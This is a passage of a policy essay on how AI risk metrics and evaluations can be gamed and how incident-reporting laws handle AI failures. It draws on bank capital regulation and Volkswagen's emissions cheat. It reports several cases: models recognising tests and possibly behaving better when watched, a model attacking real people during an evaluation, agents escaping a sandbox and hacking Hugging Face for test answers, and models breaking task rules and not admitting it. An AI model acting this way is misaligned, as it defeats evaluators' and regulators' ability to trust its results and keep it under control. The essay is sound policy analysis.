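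## Gaming of evaluations and risk metrics

A developer whose release date depends on a test score has a reason to influence that score. Calculations of false alarms assume that nobody is trying to do so, and error rates that researchers measured before anyone had such a reason may no longer hold.

Goodhart's law, in its usual short form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who noticed the pattern in monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) notes, for example, that programmers write long, repetitive code when managers judge them by the number of lines they write.

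### How a measure stops tracking risk

People use a measure because it usually rises and falls with something they can't observe directly. A model that breaks into more simulated networks is probably more dangerous to real ones. But the count also depends on how the testers built the simulations, how many attempts they allowed and which version of the model they tested. Changing any of these costs a company much less than making the model safer. Once a lower count is worth money, the company is likely to make the cheapest change, and the count then falls while the danger stays the same. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that has run a test four ways may sincerely believe that the run with the lowest score was the most realistic.

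The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, whose model broke into twenty-three simulated networks against a threshold of twenty, could pass the test in several ways. It could choose favorable inputs, for example by simulating better-defended networks and calling them more typical. It could stay just under the threshold by releasing a slightly weaker version that breaks into nineteen. Or it could tune the model to refuse the tasks in the test while keeping the skill.

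An outsider would have a different problem with each kind of gaming. Choosing favorable inputs leaves a written record of the assumptions, which another expert can dispute. If the threshold is twenty networks, a model version that breaks into nineteen really is a little safer, so an outsider would find nothing false. But it is about as dangerous as one that breaks into twenty, and the rule treats the two quite differently. Tuning a model to the test doesn't show in the score, and only a new test would reveal it.

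### Mehta's formulas

Mehta's proposal makes a good test case because it defines the three metrics that set a developer's restrictions. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving system could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of computing operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the autonomy of the most autonomous system the industry has built. R is the model's reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

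A model with C = 10^27, A = 0.8 and R = 0.1 scores 8 × 10^25. If the developer reclassifies its reach (R) as 0.02, the score drops to 1.6 × 10^25 without any change to the system. In Mehta's illustration the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the reclassification alone would move the model out of that tier.

A change of that size is easy to defend. Mehta sets R at 0.15 for a research agent that only about 400 employees use, because the agent also writes code into an automated pipeline that feeds the company's public products. A developer that counted the 400 users and left out the pipeline would find a very small reach and arrive at a much lower figure without stating anything untrue.

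Mehta's proposal partly addresses gaming. The coordinator assigns ranges to A and R and uses the top of each, so a developer that discloses little gets wide ranges and a high score. In the worked example, this doubles the score from about 3.2 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the system in the strictest tier. The rule does little against a developer that discloses a lot but frames it favorably, because detailed disclosure then narrows the ranges around values that are too low.

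The relative scales cause another problem even without gaming. If the most widely deployed model doubles its reach, its R stays at 1 and everyone else's R halves. The industry's total ECAR then falls even though AI systems affect more people. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage, but the index meant to tighten the rules when the industry speeds up relies mainly on that total.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. Each tester's hours count in proportion to the tester's independence and access:

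CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0, and access only through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders and gives this example:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
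| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The illustrative minimum for a high-risk system is 1,000, so this developer is 412 short. Its own team can close the gap with about 1,370 more hours, since each counts for 0.3. Ten people could log those in less than four weeks by repeating the attacks they tried last quarter, and would probably learn nothing. The institute could close the same gap with 412 hours of new work if the developer gave it full access. (The weight for contractors also assumes that testers stay fairly independent of a company that pays them.)

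Mehta sensibly wants a pilot to discount duplicated work and reward breadth, but someone would have to judge whether two attacks are really the same. Testing time is most valuable before a model's release, and some testers say they are getting far less of it, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

The third metric, the Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), runs from 0 to 1. Evaluators give the model a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks, and record how consistently it refuses what it should, follows its policies and limits its use of tools. Mehta's example system scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

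Because the test set is fixed, developers can train models on its tasks. Suppose the set had 1,000 tasks and the score were the share that the model handled safely. A developer could raise a model's score from 0.62 to 0.75 by training it on 130 of the tasks it had failed, regardless of how it behaved outside the set. Developers can also train on test tasks by accident. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training data.

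Mehta points out that a developer can't escape the restrictions by testing less, because a low CRTH tightens them. But a developer can still move each of the three numbers by whatever method is easiest for that number.

### Staying under the threshold

Developers can plan around a fixed threshold. A company that expects a score of 5.2 × 10^25 can reduce the system's reach on paper, or delay one feature, and score 4.9 × 10^25 instead. Mehta therefore prefers thresholds that move with the industry, because a developer can't easily time a release to stay below a threshold it doesn't know.

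There is little direct evidence that AI developers do this, partly because outsiders can't distinguish a model that is truly below a threshold from one that someone has argued below it. A dispute from November 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic decided that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up this research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close.

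None of this shows that Anthropic gamed anything, and Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the model had stayed below its next threshold for biological weapons. But Mowshowitz also asked in the review what result would have crossed that threshold, which seems to me the harder objection to answer.

If no one has specified the threshold as a number in advance, a developer can conclude that each model is somewhat stronger than the last but still below the threshold, without changing any scores. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report.

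### What banks did with their own risk models

Banks provide better evidence on companies that calculate their own risk scores, because their estimates can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repaid. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Until 2007 the international rules, the Basel standards, sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. The new version, Basel II, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

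*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the new approach in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted it. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, therefore, a firm could owe money to two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

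For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. The lower estimates reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Safer borrowers can't explain the gap, because the comparison is within firms. Across all the loans under the new approach, banks put the average default probability at 1.8%, but actual default rates were 2.1% to 3.0% a year. By a rough calculation, using the actual rates would have raised required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

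The banks apparently had some idea of the risk. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the others, even though their models rated the first group as safer. Banks also understated risk more when they had more to gain from it, for instance when they were short of capital.

Banks don't seem to have simply falsified their estimates, because they did not significantly lower the estimate for an existing loan when it moved to the new approach. The problem was worse in new lending. In 2010, actual default rates exceeded predictions by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks may have found more customers whose risk the models underestimated.

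The study covers one country between 2008 and 2012, and mostly loans of at least €1.5 million. It cites three other papers that confirmed the result in different settings. The most worrying detail for AI is that supervisors had examined and approved these models. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A test can therefore rank systems correctly and still understate the danger of all of them.

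The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, acknowledged the incentive in a summary published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In 2017 it responded with an output floor. A bank's total risk figure can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, whatever its own models produce. (This is a minimum, though Mehta describes it as a cap on the modeled figure.) A bank's own models can therefore lower the figure by at most 27.5%, as Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* explains. The EU wrote the floor into law in 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*.

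A floor limits the gain from gaming but doesn't remove it. A bank whose honest estimate is 95% of the standard figure can still report 72.5%. In the German data, the average risk weight, the share of a loan that counts toward the capital requirement, was 49.0% for loans under the new approach and 61.6% for the others. The first figure is about 80% of the second, which is above 72.5%, so the floor might not have affected the average loan. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans and the floor applies to a bank's total.

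### When the product recognizes the test

A loan is equally risky whether or not a regulator is looking at it, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over, so the measurements were accurate during the test but useless as a guide to emissions on the road.

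With AI, nobody has to write such software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models now often recognize that they are being evaluated.

Gaming can make a passed test much weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 models were dangerous and the test caught 90 of them, so a model that passed had only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 18 of them, and 82 pass along with 9,405 safe models. A model that passes then has a 0.86% chance of being dangerous, hardly better than the 1% chance before testing. A failed test is still some evidence of danger, since it raises the chance from 1% to about 3.5%.

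*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings give developers a reason not to dismiss a failure because the model thought the situation was unreal. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

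Recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. A LessWrong writer, cheema (2026), calls this evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognizes a test but offers little on how that changes its behavior. The missing information bears on a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, reported in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Improvements from training should carry over to ordinary use, but improvements from awareness may not.

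Scores can also overstate risk. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that all five models in one set of AISI tests sometimes broke the rules of a task, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

### Why a better metric wears out too

When a test is no longer informative, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one. Gasser and colleagues accept that new tests are necessary but argue that they don't solve the problem, because developers learn what evaluators look for in the new test too. Their next models do well on it, and the score again stops reflecting how the models behave in ordinary use.

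A finished model doesn't normally learn from a test, so it is an overstatement to say that models adapt while evaluators are still testing them. The adaptation comes in the next round of training, and developers decide what goes into that. Keeping test material out of training can therefore considerably slow the decline in a test's usefulness.

*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) finds that banks' underreporting of risk rose by 50% after a change in US rules that was meant to capture the risk of their trading positions more accurately. Stricter requirements alone may not help either, since they increase the benefit of a low risk score. In the theoretical model of *Rational blinders*, tightening capital requirements alone can lead more banks to adopt optimistic risk models, and the banks' risks can then increase.

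Gasser and colleagues propose that overseers regularly check whether each metric still measures what it is meant to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top systems that all score alike, and gains on tests that don't appear in real use. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone revalidated it, and several evaluators with different incentives would do the work.

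This is good advice, but the German banks were already required to follow a version of it. They had to validate their models every year and adjust any whose estimates did not match actual defaults, yet the estimates were too low in every year of the study. AI overseers would have a harder job, because banks see thousands of defaults a year and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.

### Testing the remedies

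Mehta's main defense is a set of standard scoring tables, which list the A and R values that any trained evaluator should assign to a given kind of system. If regulators also copied Basel's percentage, the model with a standard score of 8 × 10^25 could not go below 5.8 × 10^25, so reclassifying it to 1.6 × 10^25 would no longer get it out of the strictest tier. A system with a standard score of up to about 6.9 × 10^25 could still be brought below the 5 × 10^25 threshold.

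Tables also create a new way to game the rules. The old Basel categories were tables of this kind, and critics soon objected that they encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans within each category, which earned more for the same capital. An AI developer whose table has a low value for "internal use only" could likewise connect an internal agent to more and more company systems while staying in that category. Even so, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favor simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets without weighting them for risk. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule based on training compute alone. Compute leaves much less room for dispute than autonomy or reach, but the rule would treat an isolated model like one with millions of users.

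Mehta also proposes that developers publish both their own score and the standard one, so that outsiders can see the difference. The largest American banks already calculate their capital both ways, and the stricter result applies. In March 2026 US regulators proposed dropping the calculation based on banks' own models, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

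A gap between a company's score for its own system and the score from a table proves little without a third number for comparison, because the company's score may be more accurate. In Germany, interest rates provided that third number because they showed what the banks thought when their own money was at stake. Mehta concedes that AI has no such price. A developer's statements to customers about the same system's autonomy might partly substitute for one.

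Outside audits did not prevent the German understatement. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors reviewing models that complex mostly end up checking whether each one is reasonable, and these all were. Researchers found the bias by comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. An AI audit could do the same by having a second team score the system before that team sees the developer's figures. Mehta's audit rights and penalties for misreporting would be more useful with such a comparison.

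Trailing averages, which base the restrictions on several past scores, work well against brief manipulation. With a four-quarter average, a developer that reports 1.6 × 10^25 instead of 8 × 10^25 for one quarter still averages 6.4 × 10^25 and stays in the strictest tier. If it reports the lower figure for a second quarter, the average falls to 4.8 × 10^25 and it leaves that tier. The average also delays real warnings, because a system that truly grows from 1.6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 would enter the strictest tier only in its third quarter at the higher level. Mehta deals with this by using short windows and by letting a dangerous test result tighten the controls at once. However, that test result brings back a fixed threshold that developers can plan around.

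Unannounced tests keep a developer from preparing a model for particular tasks. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has moved to open up its stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a crisis. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to invite comments every year on the tests' models and scenarios, and to average the results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in a test, but it also shows the banks what to prepare for. An AI evaluator could publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the individual tasks secret.

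Secrecy of that kind keeps developers from gaming a test, but it doesn't stop a model from recognizing the test by itself. Volkswagen's software would have defeated a surprise inspection as easily as a scheduled one if the inspectors had used the standard procedure. They needed measurements from ordinary driving to catch it. The equivalent for AI is monitoring after release. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that this field still lacks validated methods and a common terminology.

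## What counts as a reportable incident

When tests miss a danger, an incident may be the first sign of it. Regulators usually hear of an incident only if the developer reports it, and the law requires a report only if the incident fits a definition. If that definition sets too high a threshold, a developer can obey the law without the warning ever reaching anyone who could act on it.

### The definitions and deadlines

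California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), and harm such as death or bodily injury results.
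- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm.

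Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

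Only some of these duties apply yet. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines for the three states. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report incidents since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce this duty until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, but lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in July (*EU AI Act Readiness*, The National Law Review).

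| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
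| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, or 2 in urgent cases |

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, defines "undue delay" as more than five days for a cybersecurity breach and more than fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

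### The Hugging Face break-in under state law

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena compared the incident with the elements of that category, using information that was public that month.

| Element | For a duty to report | Against |
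|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they hid anything |
| It happened outside a test designed to provoke this behavior | The test measured hacking skill on set tasks and did not include an attack on a real company | The agents were in a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking |
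| It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The agents carried out a real attack without human instruction | Most improvements in capability raise the possible damage, and this attack was far from mass harm |

The duty to report exists only if all three elements are met. If a lawyer gave each element a 50% chance of being met, independent of the others, the chance that OpenAI had to report would be one in eight.

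The second element is the most disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but the work wasn't finished. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

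Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but the present definition doesn't require a report until the developer knows what the investigation would find. It usually takes an investigation to establish whether an agent deceived its developer or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen.

### The Hugging Face break-in under EU law

Lawyers disagree about whether the break-in was a "serious incident" under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support, although it concludes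 that the break-in was reportable. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't settle the matter.

EU lawmakers and the Commission also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. The Next Web notes that the reporting duty begins once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model it had never released. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a company loses control of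 a model and this affects the EU market.

The Commission can argue that the Act applies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a working company is operating under those conditions, even if nobody meant to test it there. But the experts cited in the same article still think the Act doesn't apply. Whether it does will affect other developers too, because Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar break-ins during tests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

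OpenAI notified the EU anyway. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts may be true, since the companies briefed the Commission and Benifei sits in the Parliament.

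A later OpenAI filing concerned a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report but would not give the date. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are a preliminary step before formal proceedings. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests,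 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of December 6, the Commission had not opened them and was still assessing the companies' replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

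Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act treats risk assessment and incident reporting as separate duties, so the Commission could win on risk assessment without settling whether the break-in was reportable.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in reporting rules by applying eight criteria of its own to ten incidents. The criteria are meant to determine whether an incident needs an international response.

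An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether a rule excludes it, as many laws exclude military uses. The assessor immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if they caused no harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For anything else, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents had the same cause and, if so, judges them together. The assessor also considers the type and severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it does irreversible damage in other countries, and whether a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems share.

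Five of the ten incidents escalated. They were a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a flood of sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others led to a lower-level alert. In one, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

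The other three did not meet the criteria. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. In the last, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The assessors reasoned that AI could have helped detect that danger but had not caused it.

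The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, so these results can't be treated as a success rate. The escalations of the deepfakes and the psychological harm are also doubtful, because each reached only level 3 of 5 in any single category of harm and escalation on severity requires level 4. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their scale cannot add up harm across categories. The ricin case has the problem that Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws, since an investigation might have shown whether AI was involved.

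The exercise is more useful for the four weaknesses it found in existing laws.

SB 53 makes the theft of a model's weights reportable only once harm follows. A developer may notice the theft within hours but never learn what the thieves did with the weights. It then has no duty to report the theft, while the people who see the harm may not know where it came from. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no one party can see both the event and its consequences.

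One model for AI incident reporting is the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza must be reported. The list works partly because a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Theft of model weights would suit a similar list for AI because it is a fairly definite event. "Loss of control" is harder to define, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted only because the agents' escape was so blatant. Arnold and Llerena would treat loss of control or deception as enough to make an incident reportable, but an incident could also be reportable without either.

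SB 53 applies its damage test to each incident separately and has no provision for adding incidents up. At its peak, for example, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the millions of images together at 4 or 5.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU rule for banks and other financial firms, requires firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. Suppose one faulty update causes twelve outages, each affecting 10,000 different clients. None of the outages alone reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000.

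*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) finds the same weakness in the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, which assumes that one system fails on one occasion. The paper cites the espionage campaign, in which the attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. The high-risk rules have been postponed, which at least gives the Commission time to revise the guidance.

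Adding up incidents also requires someone who can see all of them. A coordinator could compare reports from several developers, but those reports would not have been enough to uncover one of the Russian operations. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors pieced it together from evidence that no AI company held.

A developer that wants to know whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" must first list those obligations, decide what would violate each one, and work out how a violation would appear in its data. The American threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is much easier to apply but excludes almost all incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall far below that threshold.

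DORA again takes a middle course, with several measurable thresholds. Besides the number of clients affected, they include an outage of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. The loss threshold is thousands of times lower than California's $1 billion, although a bank can measure its losses from an outage more easily than an AI developer can measure harm to third parties.

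Reporting rules that treat harms as single events work poorly for harms with no clear beginning or end. In 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a law counted this as an incident, companies would have to report it every week and officials would soon stop paying attention, but if it didn't, nobody would ever have to report it.

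### Escalating when the rate changes

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already handle fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

Suppose the share of a chatbot's users who show these risk factors normally varies between 0.06% and 0.08% a week. A regulator could require a report if the share exceeds 0.09% in any week, or stays above 0.08% for four weeks. If a new version of the model then raised the share from 0.07% to 0.10%, the developer would have to report it within a week. With 800 million users, that increase would mean 240,000 more users with these risk factors.

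Before a regulator could set tolerances, developers would need to agree on common definitions and measure continuously. OpenAI's risk factors only partly overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in conversations with Claude, and the published figures come from one-off studies. Without agreed definitions and data, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline, and could lower its reported rate by adjusting its detection software without helping any users.

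A rule based on change also permits whatever level of harm exists when monitoring begins. If the chatbot grew from 800 million users to 1 billion and the share stayed at 0.07%, the number of people at risk would rise from 560,000 to 700,000 without triggering an alert. The regulator could also miss a slow increase if it kept updating the baseline. The rule therefore needs a fixed ceiling too. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to define in advance the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues' proposal allows for such ceilings.

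### Near misses and the number of reports

No binding AI law requires developers to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. The EU comes closest. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a Commission reporting template that covers near-miss data, but developers fill it in only after a serious incident. Aviation rules, by contrast, require near misses to be investigated without seeking to assign blame.

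The exposed database in the stress test shows what such a duty could catch. It belonged to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

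GovAI's brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two changes would remove most of the doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The brief also recommends that independent investigators examine any incident or near miss that is serious enough, and that lawmakers require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator and specify which data developers must preserve. These tracing and data measures would also have helped in July, when Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

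The brief also recommends a trial of safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers should have to plan how to fix failures, and officials should check that they do so and share the lessons across the industry.

A wider duty to report would produce more trivial reports and so more alarm fatigue. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the threshold to the work involved, with a low threshold for short notices and a high one for detailed reports. Companies could also combine several non-urgent events into one periodic report.

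As a hypothetical example, if officials received 1,000 detailed reports a year and spent 40 hours on each, they would need 40,000 hours, or about twenty full-time staff. If they instead received 1,000 short notices, spent an hour on each, and requested a full report in 50 cases, again spending 40 hours on each report, they would need 3,000 hours, or about one and a half full-time staff.

State laws now set a very high bar for what must be reported, and the report itself requires little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would lower the bar to include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. "Unexpected" would be hard to enforce, because only the developer knows what it expected. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the authority to refine such terms over time.

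Short notices also make it harder for officials to choose which cases to pursue. They would not have learned from a one-paragraph notice about Hugging Face how secure the test environment was or what instructions the agents had received, and the seriousness of the escape depends largely on those details. Officials would need the power to demand them.

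## What developers report and what they withhold

Even a regulator with the power to demand details must first know that an incident occurred, and for most incidents only the developer can tell it. The developer also bears most of the burden of reporting.

### When silence pays

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer R in legal fees, delayed releases and lost customers. If the developer says nothing, someone else discovers the incident with probability q, and the regulator then imposes a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money will stay silent when

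R > q × F.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, which is €600 million for a developer with sales of €20 billion. If filing a report would cost that developer €50 million, it can expect to lose less money by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below about 8%.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. With a fine of €60 million, staying silent would be cheaper for the developer than reporting unless the chance of discovery was above 83%. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the fine alone gives a developer no reason to make a report that costs more than that, even if discovery is certain.

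Besides the fine, a company caught concealing an incident loses whatever an honest report would have cost it, and customers may trust it less. If those losses came to €250 million on top of the €60 million fine, concealment would save the company money on average only when the chance of discovery was below 16%. Reputation may therefore deter concealment more than the law does, at least for incidents that customers care about.

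A developer can also avoid finding out about risks and incidents it would have to report. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The law limits this by requiring a published framework on how the company assesses such risks, and the EU goes further by requiring developers to assess serious risks and keep track of incidents. But a developer can still satisfy a duty to search by searching superficially. If a thorough review of old logs has a 30% chance of turning up an incident that costs €50 million to report, the review carries an expected reporting cost of €15 million, on top of the cost of the review itself.

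OpenAI found its Australian break-in through a review of this kind, which it began only after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

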